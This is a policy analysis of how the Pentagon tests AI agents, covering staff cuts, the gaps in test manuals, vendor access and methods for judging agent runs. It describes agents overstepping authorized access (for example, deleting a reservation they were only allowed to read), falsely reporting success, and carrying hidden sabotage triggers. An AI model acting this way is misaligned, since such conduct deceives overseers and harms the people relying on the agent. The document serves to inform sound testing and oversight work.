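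The order also ended contractor support within seven days. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, managed the central store of test data, so the director's staff lost access to it for about two months, even though their legal right to the data had not changed.

GAO's evidence of harm comes mostly from action officers, who know the work well but also have an interest in a larger office. Military Times notes that the finding concerns a risk and that GAO did not identify a fielded system with an undetected fault. But undetected faults are hard to count, and the Pentagon has offered little evidence that the cuts did no harm. Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year, but by May 2026 the office had not delivered the report Congress had ordered on the effects of the cuts.

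Congress has since required the Secretary to request enough money for the director to fulfill the office's legal duties. In an August letter, lawmakers who oppose the cuts argue that the Pentagon is not meeting this requirement (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They also say that the director's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from the office's website by July 31. Section 139 requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version but does not mention a website, so the removal may be lawful. It still weakens the director, whose main power after a test is to report on it.

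Expertise is also in short supply. DOT&E writes in its chapter on *Test and Evaluation Resources* that quantifying the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems requires skills in software integration and data analytics. Its cyber test teams need more people who understand AI-based attack and defense. DOT&E plans to study what expertise the Pentagon's test workforce lacks after the recent reductions.

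### Combining the tests

The March 2026 annual report also includes a plan to reduce or eliminate the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing. DOT&E wants to draw on data from a system's whole life, including the manufacturer's tests, security certification and the early use of minimum viable products. It would join programs early to help write testable requirements and would work with companies to build diagnostics into their software.

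In December 2025, GAO recommended involving testers early and testing in repeated cycles. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's thirteen recommendations, partly with five, and rejected one. Early involvement would especially help with agents, because engineers can cheaply add a log of every tool call at the start, while adding one after fielding may require a new contract.

Sharing judgments with a vendor puts testers' independence at greater risk than sharing data does. Suppose the vendor of the force-allocation agent hands over logs from 500 successful runs that all began with complete, on-time status reports. An operational tester who counts them as half the evidence has let the vendor choose half the test. The tester can reduce this problem by choosing some of the scenarios, obtaining the raw logs and writing the evaluation without the vendor. Section 4171 still supports that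 arrangement for major programs. But auditing the vendor's 500 runs takes more staff time than reading a summary, and the office has fewer people to do it.

A tester who spent a year helping to shape an agent early in its development may be reluctant to report that it doesn't work. A larger office could assign one person to advise the program and another to evaluate it, but this is harder when one action officer covers four programs.

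### Waivers and the Pentagon's AI office

In January 2026 the Pentagon's AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive non-statutory requirements in testing, contracting and hiring (Kane and Chaudhry, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, 2026). The strategy also calls for the Pentagon to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release.

The board cannot waive section 4171, because it is a statute, but it can waive requirements in Pentagon instructions, which provide much of what makes an operational test realistic. For an agent too small to count as a major program, nearly every test requirement is probably non-statutory, so the board has the most power over the systems that the director is least likely to review. A duty to certify each waiver to Congress, like the Secretary's under section 4172, would preserve most of the board's speed and leave a record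 of what was not tested.

Kane and Chaudhry think that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but they object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts. In May 2026, the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. A presidential memorandum in June named assurance, meaning work to ensure that AI is reliable and controllable, as one of its four pillars but, according to Kane and Chaudhry, did not assign the work to an office or direct funding for it.

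The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has a Responsible AI Division whose tasks include rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, as well as reducing barriers to adoption, according to GAO's October 2026 report. As of February 2026, the office had filled only three of its ten authorized responsible AI positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

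The department's council for coordinating such work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on GAO's findings. Officials in four parts of the department said that during the gap they ran into problems that collaboration would have helped solve. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staffing shortage.

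GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use case each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said none of their system's requirements matched the department's responsible AI principles, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs. Ten selected cases can't show how common these gaps are across the department.

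Filling the positions would not make the AI office organizationally independent. The office leads Agent Network, so its testers would be assessing their own office's program. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office from under the Deputy Secretary to under the research and engineering chief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Section 139 requires the test director to be independent of that chief, among other officials. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the AI office, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had let the office work much more quickly. He may well be right, since a shorter path between researchers and users should help the office deliver software, but it does not help the office report problems with that software.

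### What a tester can learn through an interface

A commercial model usually runs on servers that its vendor controls or in a government cloud that the vendor maintains. Testers send it text and receive text or tool calls. The vendor normally keeps to itself the training data and the weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine the model's behavior. Vendors do this because the weights are very valuable and every extra copy gives spies another chance to steal them.

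Testers can do a lot of operational testing with access only to an agent's interface. For example, staff officers can plan a hundred river crossings with the force-allocation agent and a hundred without it, and testers can compare the plans. If the contract gives testers the full log of tool calls, they can also examine the steps the agent took. Other questions are harder to answer without access to the agent's internals.

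| What the tester wants to know | What an interface reveals | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent help the headquarters? | A good deal, if real staff use it in trials | Complete logs of tool calls |
| Is this the model that passed last month? | Large changes in behavior, but not small ones | A version that the vendor cannot alter, or a copy of the weights |
| Did the model see the test questions in training? | Very little | Training records, or new questions kept secret |
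| Did the model or a hidden filter refuse the request? | Often nothing certain | The vendor's instructions to the model and its filter settings |
| Does a rare phrase trigger harmful behavior? | Only what the tester happens to try | Training records and study of the weights, with no guarantee |

The last row shows that repeated testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. If a phrase that triggers sabotage appears in one of every million ordinary requests, 10,000 randomly chosen test runs have only about a 1 percent chance of including it. Having the weights makes the search easier but doesn't guarantee that testers will find the trigger, because nobody can yet read a large model's future behavior from its weights. A more dependable benefit of holding a copy is that testers can freeze the test article, run it offline as often as they like, and know that nobody has changed it between runs.

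The interface also complicates the limits on contractors. A vendor that hosts a model can remotely adjust a filter or repair a fault during the test, and the testers may never know. The vendor may also decide what the logs record, which gives it some control over the data even though the law bars contractors from setting the criteria for collecting it.

The test director has a right only to the department's own records, so most of this access has to come from the contract. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that contracts require vendors to share information about design techniques and engineering practices, partly to prevent "hidden AI", components that testers don't know are there. For agents, a useful contract would also fix the model version during a test, require notice of every change and give the government the raw logs. The Pentagon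 has the most leverage before it signs, because once thousands of staff depend on a model, a vendor can refuse a request for better access with less fear of losing the contract.

### What government institutes and outside evaluators can add

The British government's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation are specialist bodies that test advanced models. Under voluntary agreements, companies have given both of them access to models before release. That access can include conversations with the engineers who built the model and versions without the usual safeguards, neither of which a program office gets from an ordinary subscription.

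Outside testers can find faults that a vendor missed. In September 2025, OpenAI said that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take control of the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

An institute can examine a model's general weaknesses once, and every agency that uses the model can benefit. Universities and nonprofit evaluators can do some of the same work and publish more freely. But they usually lack the Pentagon's operators, classified networks and intelligence about enemy methods, so they can't determine whether a Pacific headquarters will make better decisions with a particular agent. They also have no power to delay a Pentagon program. A company can end a voluntary agreement.

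An institute could sensibly test the model while an operational test agency tests the agent built on it, with the real tools and staff. The institute would need to tell the agency which version of the model it examined and what it tried, because a finding that one version resisted attack is of limited use if the headquarters later installs a different one.

### The case for speed

Hegseth has argued for speed more openly than most defense secretaries. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Military Times. The argument rests on the premises that delay leads to deaths, that users find faults faster than testers do, and that software is easy to correct.

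Delaying a new system does harm only if it is better than what the unit already has. People died when the corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day late, and a commander who lacks a useful planning agent during a war is also worse off. But the Patriots that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were in service on time. The harm from a delay therefore depends on how well the system works, which operational testing is supposed to determine.

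Users find many faults quickly. The staff who use agents on GenAI.mil run far more sessions than any test agency could stage, on tasks that testers would never have thought of. They are good at noticing broken connections and useless drafts, but much worse at noticing plausible mistakes. If the force-allocation agent recommends the second-best transport company, the trucks arrive, the crossing goes ahead, and nobody learns that a better plan existed. Kane and Chaudhry add that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates can make operators defer too readily. Some faults appear only when an enemy provokes them, so users find them in combat. Finding a fault helps only if users report it and someone reads the report.

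The third premise is that software is easy to correct, and it is easier to correct than a badly designed gun. A team can change an agent's instructions or remove a dangerous tool in an afternoon. But it can't retrain a commercial model, so fixing a fault in the model may have to wait for the vendor. A correction can also break something else, as happened repeatedly with the F-35's 30R08 release. And it can't undo an action the agent has already taken, such as deleting a database or sending a fuel convoy down the wrong road.

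A simple calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of being sound, and a one-month test would reliably catch a serious fault. A sound agent brings one unit of benefit a month. A faulty one does *h* units of harm a month for the *d* months it takes users to notice and correct the fault. On average, skipping the test has these effects:

Gain: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 units

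Cost: 0.1 × *h* × *d* units

Skipping the test is worthwhile if *h* × *d*, the monthly harm from a fault times the months it lasts, is less than 9. For an agent that formats meeting notes, a fault might do one unit of harm a month and last a month, so *h* × *d* is 1 and the Pentagon should skip the test. For the force-allocation agent in wartime, a fault might do ten units of harm a month for six months, so *h* × *d* is 60 and the test would be well worth the delay. These numbers are invented, and no real test catches every fault, but the calculation shows how each premise affects the decision. Urgency raises the benefit of fielding early, and quick discovery and easy correction reduce *d*, but none of them reduces *h*.

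The Pentagon could therefore approve low-harm office agents with little independent testing and save its few testers for agents that affect operations. This requires estimating *h* and *d* for each agent, and a program office with a deadline has a reason to guess low. An independent tester could check those estimates in a few days, long before a full operational test is possible.

Testing can also speed up adoption. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators bypass systems they don't trust, and that they learn to distrust a model when nobody has identified how it fails. The Pentagon's responsible AI policy similarly says that demonstrated trustworthiness overcomes hesitation. If they are right, a headquarters that receives an untested agent in 30 days may start relying on it later than one that receives a tested agent in 60 days.

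## Which test rules cover a tool-using agent

Suppose a program office buys the force-allocation agent for a theater headquarters and gives its testers 60 days. Before planning, the testers need to know which rules apply. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI excludes generative AI, the kind of model that drives the agent. The rules they must still follow cover software and cybersecurity in general, and most other guidance on AI is only advice.

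Statutes, directives, instructions and manuals bind program offices and testers, while guidebooks advise them. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) describes instructions and manuals as setting out what programs must do and guidebooks as adding detail. A program on the test director's oversight list needs the director's approval to depart from the AI manual, but no program needs approval to depart from a guidebook.

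### What the AI manual requires

*DoD Manual 5000.101* took effect on December 9, 2024. The test director's office wrote it to add AI procedures to the general instruction on operational testing. It applies to AI-enabled systems on every acquisition pathway and focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labeled with the right answers. A typical case is a classifier that uses photographs of parked trucks to label each truck as working or damaged.

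The manual divides the photographs into four sets. Developers train the classifier on the first set and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers so that both groups measure performance in the same way. The developers never see the fourth, the independent test set, because a developer who has seen its photographs can train the classifier to get them right. This set can't repeat any photograph from the other sets, and it has to represent real operations and include conditions missing from training, such as trucks under snow. An intermediary, which the manual calls a "trusted agent", helps the testers maintain it.

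The test strategy has to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Suppose 60 of 200 trucks are damaged, and the classifier flags 50 trucks, 45 of them correctly:

Precision (share of flagged trucks that are damaged) = 45 ÷ 50 = 90 percent

Recall (share of damaged trucks that the classifier flags) = 45 ÷ 60 = 75 percent

Accuracy (share of all trucks labeled correctly) = (45 + 135) ÷ 200 = 90 percent

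The strategy must also include a model card, which is a short document describing the model's purpose, test performance and limits. A data card does the same for the data.

Testers must then attack the system. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the model's training or test data, for example by labeling wrecked trucks as working. In evasion, the attacker deceives the finished model, perhaps by painting a damaged truck to look intact. Testers must also try to extract information from the model by querying it. Other tests examine whether operators can predict the system's behavior and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected.

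The manual's requirements continue after fielding. Each program needs a monitoring plan to identify changes that require more testing. Testers must help units detect data drift, which occurs when incoming data stop resembling the model's training data. They must also support automatic alerts and ways to return to an earlier version if performance falls.

Testers are also supposed to work with the program manager to require access in the contract, including access to the training data and the model's trained parameters. A vendor of a commercial language model would probably refuse much of this, but the program office can at least cite the manual when it negotiates.

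### The sentence that excludes agents

Paragraph 1.1.b excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" from the manual's scope until test procedures for them mature. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The language model in the force-allocation agent is generative AI, and vendors commonly use reinforcement learning to teach such models to use tools, so the agent could fall under both exclusions.

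If the headquarters also used the truck classifier, the manual would cover that component, but it gives no rule for dividing a mixed system. A program office could test the classifier thoroughly without testing the model that decides what to do about the damaged trucks.

Although the office excluded generative AI, the manual requires test plans to account for hallucinations, which it defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. Hallucination is mainly a problem of generative AI, so the office evidently had such systems in mind when it excluded them.

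The exclusion was defensible in 2024. Testers can't calculate recall without a count of all the right answers, and nobody can list every good way to reassign units across a theater, so requiring a recall score for the force-allocation agent could have produced a number with little meaning. A secret set of photographs works for testing a classifier, which sees only what the testers show it, but the agent chooses which records to read. Its testers would have to build a simulated theater and keep it secret, with databases that could answer any query the agent made.

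But the exclusion is broader than this argument supports. Secret scenarios, a model card, a monitoring plan and a way to restore an earlier version would all be useful for an agent, and none of them depends on supervised learning. The office could have excluded only the dataset procedures and the metrics. It set no deadline for the update, and the 2025 cuts have left it less able to develop the procedures the update depends on.

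As of July 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still included the December 2024 manual, with no changes recorded. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* showed no replacement for the general instruction through June. Both lists included other changes from 2026, so a revision by then would probably have appeared on them. A later revision is possible.

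### The rules that still bind

The exclusion removes the AI procedures, but the general instruction still requires realistic operational tests. The official list also includes a separate manual on operational testing of software, and an agent is software. Testers therefore still have to judge whether the headquarters does its job better with the agent, but they have to work out for themselves how to test a system that may take a different route on every run.

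Cybersecurity rules also apply. The Department of War's manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, sets procedures for finding cyber weaknesses during development. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reports that the manual covers all department systems. The manual should help testers find out whether an intruder could take over the agent's server, but an agent on a well-protected server can still send the wrong trucks.

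Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, has some of the Pentagon's strongest test requirements for AI. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The force-allocation agent selects transport companies, so it falls outside the directive. The directive would apply if the headquarters connected the agent to a missile battery and let it choose what to fire at. Three senior officials would have to approve the system before formal development, and a slightly different group of three before fielding.

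The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) reproduces the directive's test requirements. Testers must analyze unanticipated behavior that emerges from the system as a whole. After initial operational testing, they must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. The military service that owns the weapon must monitor it for changes that require new tests. These requirements do not depend on the type of AI, so they would apply to a weapon that used a language model. Its testers would still lack approved operational test procedures for the model, because Manual 5000.101 excludes language models.

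How these rules apply depends on where the agent comes from and what it controls:

| Rule | Agent bought by a program office | Agent built by a staff officer on GenAI.mil | Agent that selects and fires on targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| General operational test instruction | Binds | Doubtful, since no program acquires the agent | Binds |
| Manual 5000.101 | Excludes the language model | Excludes the language model | Excludes the language model |
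| Cyber developmental test manual | Binds | Should bind the platform; unclear for each agent | Binds |
| Directive 3000.09 | Does not apply | Does not apply | Binds |

The middle column covers by far the most agents and has the fewest clear obligations. This is reasonable for an agent that drafts meeting notes. It becomes a problem when an officer builds a small force-allocation agent in an afternoon and the headquarters gradually starts relying on it. The agent can become as consequential as a purchased system without anyone making the acquisition decision that would trigger the general instruction.

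### What the guidebooks add

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is for government teams that test AI during development. Its premise is that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs are unpredictable and can be sensitive to small changes in input. It treats AI that follows human-written rules as ordinary software that needs no special methods.

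It advises testers to join a program early and make sure they can test its requirements. It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property. For the force-allocation agent, engineers might prove that the control loop never issues a reassignment without the commander's approval, but they could not use the same methods to prove that the reassignment was wise.

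The guidebook leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to future releases. It briefly describes reinforcement learning as a model making a series of choices in a changing and perhaps hostile environment, with no known correct output for each choice. That description fits the force-allocation agent well, so the agent's testers would most need the chapters that are missing. In June 2025, Jordan and Sparrow were inviting people to help with a second version. A year later, DAU's log still listed only the first.

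The autonomous systems guidebook, published in September 2025, excludes business systems and decision aids that do not physically act, as well as commercial systems not intended for military use. The force-allocation agent is a decision aid, so the guidebook does not cover it. The exclusions are partly meant to keep the document short, so they do not imply that decision aids are safe. Several of the recommended methods would still work for the agent. One is the assurance case, which consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for it and the argument that connects the two. Another is runtime assurance, in which a simpler mechanism monitors the system during operation and intervenes if the system exceeds set limits.

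The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) has produced the most relevant advice. In May 2024 it announced test strategy frameworks that cover the AI model, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it and operational testing (CDAO, 2024). According to Lugo and Davis, the office's guidance covers how to set performance criteria for a system whose results vary and how to establish the conditions in which it works. Richard and colleagues cite the office's 2024 work on behavior that testers cannot trace to any single component, a common problem when several agents work together.

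A capable test team could build a good plan for the force-allocation agent from these sources, taking secret scenarios and monitoring from the AI manual, criteria for variable results from the AI office, and the assurance case from the autonomy guidebook. But none of these is a requirement, so if the schedule slipped, the program manager could drop any of them without a waiver from the Barrier Removal Board.

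### What Congress and the White House have proposed

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the June 2026 memorandum that Kane and Chaudhry criticized, supports assurance in general terms but gives the agent's testers no procedure they could put in a test plan.

Section 1533 of the 2026 defense authorization act directs the Pentagon to form a team from several offices and develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, due in June 2027. The framework could spare programs from each having to examine the same commercial model. But unless it defines "model" broadly, it would leave out an agent's memory, tools and control loop. Congress was still working on the 2027 authorization bill in early December 2026, so nothing in that bill binds testers yet.

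The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4697, would go much further for weapons. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on June 8, 2026, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. The bill would require realistic developmental and operational testing of every weapon it covers, even if the weapon is not on the test director's oversight list, and a service could no longer avoid that testing by choosing a faster acquisition pathway.

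The bill would require tests to include a realistic civilian presence and adversaries who adapt. Testers could also examine whether operators have enough time to think and can reject the system's recommendations. The weapons would undergo cyber tests every quarter, and the test director would keep a central record of failures and unintended behavior.

The bill would also end a weapon's approval if its algorithms, missions, targets or expected enemy countermeasures changed materially. That provision could conflict with the Pentagon's plan to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. If a new language model counts as a material change, each replacement could require another senior review. Otherwise, a weapon could keep its approval after the part that makes its decisions had been replaced.

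S. 4697's test requirements would not cover the force-allocation agent. They cover AI that recommends "courses of action" as well as targets, which sounds a lot like staff planning, but only if the AI is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. A separate section prohibits certain uses of AI across the whole Defense Department, such as monitoring people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights. That section would apply to the agent, but it does not require tests.

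The strongest practical objection to the bill is that it would give a shrunken office more work. The test director would have to set standards, approve test plans, evaluate the results and maintain the record of failures. Without more staff, the office might approve plans too quickly or delay useful weapons.

### Britain's broader directive

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024, a month before the American manual took effect. The directive covers AI across the ministry, from development through use, and makes senior officials responsible for how their organizations handle the risks. It applies to other kinds of AI as well as supervised learning, even where test methods are still immature, so a British force-allocation agent would be covered from the start.

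The broader British approach gives less detail. An American testing the truck classifier learns from Manual 5000.101 which photographs to withhold and which attacks to try. A British official responsible for an agent knows that someone must justify its use, but still has to decide what evidence would be good enough. The American approach gives testers more help with the systems it covers, but the British approach seems better for agents, because an official who has to answer for a system has a reason to look for evidence even without a standard procedure.

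The problem that Richard and colleagues found with established test methods also applies to British ones, so broader coverage does not solve it.

### Two studies with different verdicts

Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether the Pentagon's guidance is adequate for testing AI. Lugo and Davis rated its coverage of AI testing "Explicit", their highest grade. Richard and colleagues concluded that agents weaken all eight assumptions they found behind established test methods.

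The AI program that Lugo and Davis invented for their study combines imagery, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. They graded the guidance on each of five concerns as Explicit, Partial or Absent. Explicit meant the guidance contained something a program office could act on, such as a direct order, an assigned role or required content. For the AI program, they graded only testing as Explicit. Data governance, cybersecurity and traceability, lifecycle management, and human oversight were Partial.

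The grade for testing depends heavily on the AI office's frameworks. Lugo and Davis found the core instructions less specific about acceptance criteria for AI, and they included the supplementary guidance in their grade. If they had graded only the core instructions, testing would probably have dropped to Partial. They warn that a program office that overlooks the supplementary guidance may fall back on tests designed for software that always behaves the same way.

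The paper's list of governing documents also omits Manual 5000.101. Including it would have strengthened the case for a conventional targeting model and shown the gap for generative AI. One person did all the grading, so another expert might have graded some concerns differently. The paper also cautions that its results may apply less well to simpler office AI such as GenAI.mil.

For each of the 240 test practices, Richard and colleagues first identified the underlying assumptions about the system under test. They kept an assumption only if the practice's description stated or directly implied it. They then compared the assumptions with the properties of agents, such as lasting memory and the freedom to choose sources. The table applies the eight assumptions to the force-allocation agent.

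| What established tests assume | Why the force-allocation agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort the system's possible behavior into classes and test examples from each | Two reassignments can look alike, but one moves a repair unit and the other strips protection from the main attack |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent decides which reports and databases to read |
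| The system's connections to tools and other systems stay within known limits | New units and data sources join during the operation |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | An early choice affects every later step, and memory can carry over from one run to the next |
| Test evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Saved notes alter behavior while the software version stays the same |
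| The goal stays fixed | The agent changes its priorities, and a sensible update can look the same as a misreading of the commander's intent |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Two subagents can each produce a sound plan while assuming different timetables |
| A person can understand the system and stop it in time | Proposals arrive faster than the staff can check them, and approval becomes routine |

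Some of these problems predate AI agents. The Patriot at Dhahran violated the fifth assumption because its tracking became worse by the hour while its software version stayed the same. Human crews also vary from one trial to the next, remember earlier events and misunderstand their commanders, yet operational testers have evaluated their units for decades. One could argue that agents are just another variable part of a unit, which testers already know how to handle.

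This reply is partly right, but it goes too far. Testers can rely on an officer's training and on what they know about how people usually fail, but they know much less about how a language model fails. A hundred headquarters that use the same model may also make the same mistake on the same day, while a hundred human planners would probably make different ones. Experience with human units gives testers useful methods, such as repeated trials with several crews, but it does not show how many trials an agent needs.

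Designers can also restore some of the eight assumptions, so how badly an agent weakens them depends on its design. Fixing the list of databases, clearing the agent's memory after each session and requiring approval for every new tool would make the second, third and fifth assumptions much safer. The agent would lose some useful abilities, such as remembering that one company usually reports a day late, but a headquarters may sensibly accept a less capable agent that it can test properly.

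The study included no trials with real agents, and its interviewees were chosen through personal relationships. Public documents also tend to describe formal procedures and leave out the informal skill of experienced testers, who may already compensate for some of these weaknesses.

The two verdicts are compatible because they answer different questions about different systems. Lugo and Davis asked whether a program office can find clear instructions for planning AI tests. Richard and colleagues asked whether results from established tests support a prediction about how an agent will behave in service. The invented targeting program has fixed types of sensors and a defined job, while the force-allocation agent chooses its sources and keeps notes.

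Suppose the program office follows the AI office's guidance and sets a standard for variable results. The agent passes if officers judge at least 180 of 200 proposals acceptable, and they accept 186. Lugo and Davis would rightly find that explicit guidance supports this test. Six months later, the agent has thousands of new notes and access to two more databases. Richard and colleagues would object that nobody has shown why the 186 successes still apply to it. The test and its result may both be sound, but the argument for applying them to the fielded agent is now weak.

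Richard and colleagues think testers could still support narrower claims about agents if the methods mature. For the force-allocation agent, such a claim would cover one advisory role within a declared mission envelope, meaning the tasks, conditions and permissions for which officials approve the system. Testers would judge the agent's steps as well as its proposals and measure how much its behavior varies between runs. Software would check high-consequence actions against fixed rules before they took effect.

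## Defining and judging correct behavior

To support any claim about an agent, broad or narrow, testers have to choose which cases to try and decide which behavior counts as correct. They have good methods for doing both with ordinary software, but these work less well for the force-allocation agent, because similar-looking actions can have very different consequences and its tasks have no answer key.

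### Making endless cases manageable

Suppose a crossing needs 15 working trucks, and a conventional program warns the staff when a transport company has fewer. Testers can sort the possible truck counts into two classes, 0 to 14 and 15 or more, because the program should treat every number within a class alike. They can then run one test from each class to represent the rest of that class, a method called equivalence partitioning.

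Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of a class, so testers also try the values at and beside each edge, a method called boundary value analysis. If the programmer wrote "15 or fewer" instead of "fewer than 15", tests with 5 and 20 trucks would both pass, but a test with exactly 15 would expose the fault.

Other faults appear only when conditions combine. Combinatorial testing covers the combinations of a few factors without trying them all. Three factors with two values each make eight combinations, but four runs are enough to include every pair of values:

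| Run | Roads | Network | Status reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Good | On time |
| 2 | Dry | Poor | Late |
| 3 | Flooded | Good | Late |
| 4 | Flooded | Poor | On time |

The reduction in runs grows quickly as factors and values are added. Four factors with three values each make 81 combinations, but nine runs cover every pair. Covering every pair can still miss a fault that needs three conditions at once. For example, none of the four runs above combines flooded roads, a poor network and late reports.

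### Two reassignments that look alike

Richard and colleagues use two reassignments that look alike to show how sorting proposals into classes can fail. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other reassigns the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins, leaving the attacking force unprotected when it is most vulnerable. A tester who sorts proposals by type of action would class both as "unit reassignment" and test only one. If that were the maintenance reassignment, a pass would provide no evidence about the screening reassignment.

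Testers could separate these two proposals by using finer classes, based on the unit's role and the hours left before an attack. But the danger of a move depends on the whole plan. Moving the maintenance unit could be harmless on Monday but serious on Tuesday if by then it is the only unit that can repair the bridging equipment.

With 40 units, 10 destinations and 24 possible start times, the agent could also propose 9,600 single moves and about 46 million pairs of moves. Testers can cope with an autopilot's enormous number of possible inputs because they know which differences matter, but with the agent they often don't know this in advance. The best available approach is probably to sort moves by consequence, such as whether a move leaves a fighting unit without protection, fuel or ammunition, but deciding which class a move belongs in takes military judgment.

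### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever testers use to decide whether a result is correct, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a reliable one. The oracle is simple arithmetic for the truck warning and the analysts' labels for an image classifier. The force-allocation agent has neither, because good officers may prefer different proposals. Even the outcome of a real crossing is a weak oracle, since a poor plan can succeed by luck.

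Testers can still write partial oracles, which are conditions that every acceptable proposal must meet. For example, a proposal can't put a company in two places at once or have a convoy travel faster than its roads allow. Testers can also rerun a scenario with an irrelevant change, such as swapping the names of two identical companies, and check that only the names change in the proposal. These methods catch definite errors but can't show that a feasible plan is wise.

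Testers need experts to judge whether an agent behaved correctly, but experts often disagree. In *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), five people independently checked 100 runs by AI agents doing authorized hacking for actions outside the permitted scope. Although each task had a written scope, all five agreed on whether a run contained a violation in only 68 cases. Officers judging the wisdom of a troop movement would probably disagree more often, so a tester should use several officers and report how much their judgments differ.

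### Grading the result and grading the trajectory

Suppose the force-allocation agent is authorized to read the movement database but not to change it. The staff asks for trucks for the river crossing, and the most suitable company is reserved to deliver ammunition the next day. The agent discovers that its database tool also accepts changes. It deletes the reservation and proposes the company, which now appears to be free. The commander approves, the trucks arrive and the crossing succeeds.

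A tester who grades only the crossing would give this run full marks, but one who grades the trajectory would fail it at the point when the agent deleted the reservation. The failure matters even if the ammunition travels on other trucks, because nothing would have stopped the agent from deleting a more important reservation.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this kind of run a corrupt success. They tested three models on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer, and rejected any success in which the agent broke a policy, misstated facts or rules, claimed to have done something it had not, or disregarded the customer's wishes or questions. Between 27 and 78 percent of the successes failed this stricter standard, depending on the model and the task. On retail tasks, the success rate fell from 68 to 16 percent for Mistral-Large-3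 and from 61 to 27 percent for Kimi-K2-Thinking, so a program office comparing the two by final results alone would have picked the model that did worse under the stricter standard.

These figures overstate how often agents take unauthorized actions, because a misquoted price counts as much as a forbidden refund. GPT-5 was both the grader and one of the three models tested.

*ScopeBench* isolates unauthorized actions better. In its 30 tasks, an agent could reach the goal only by doing something its instructions prohibited, so a correct final answer proved a violation. Across 1,440 runs by eight models, the final answers proved 227 violations, and an AI grader that read the trajectories flagged 331 more runs. A human expert who didn't know the grader's verdicts checked 100 runs, confirming violations in 36 of 50 flagged runs and finding none in 50 unflagged ones. If the same share of all 331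 was real, checking only the final answers would miss about 240 violations, slightly more than it would catch. The violation rate should be lower in ordinary work, where an agent usually has a permitted way to finish.

Trajectory grading can also be too strict. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, built a grader that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks its runs against them. In one run, an airline agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings and earned a perfect score for the final result. The grader gave the run 85 out of 100, partly because the agent had not looked up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations. Checking is sensible because a tool call can fail silently, but the requirement came from a plan the grader had generated, not from the airline's policy. Similarly, *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which compares automatic grading with expert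 labels on more than 1,300 web-agent runs, reports that rule-based grading rejects many valid runs.

Testers need to check the result independently. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines false success, in which an agent reports that it has finished a task when it has not. A tester who reads the agent's closing message without checking the database could easily believe the task was done.

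### A declared mission envelope

A mission envelope defines a limited set of tasks and conditions for testers to sample. For the force-allocation agent, it might cover proposals to move one headquarters' 12 transport companies up to 72 hours ahead, using three named databases, when status reports are less than 12 hours old. Screening units are outside this envelope, so the agent should not propose the more dangerous of the two reassignments, which would move a screening unit.

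Developers of self-driving cars use a closely similar approach because they can't test every road in every condition. They declare an operational design domain, for example dry city streets in daylight at up to 35 miles per hour. They list what the car must be able to do there, such as yield to a pedestrian, and draw test scenarios from that domain. Richard and colleagues suggest adapting this method to command and control, so that testers can state how much of a declared domain they have covered.

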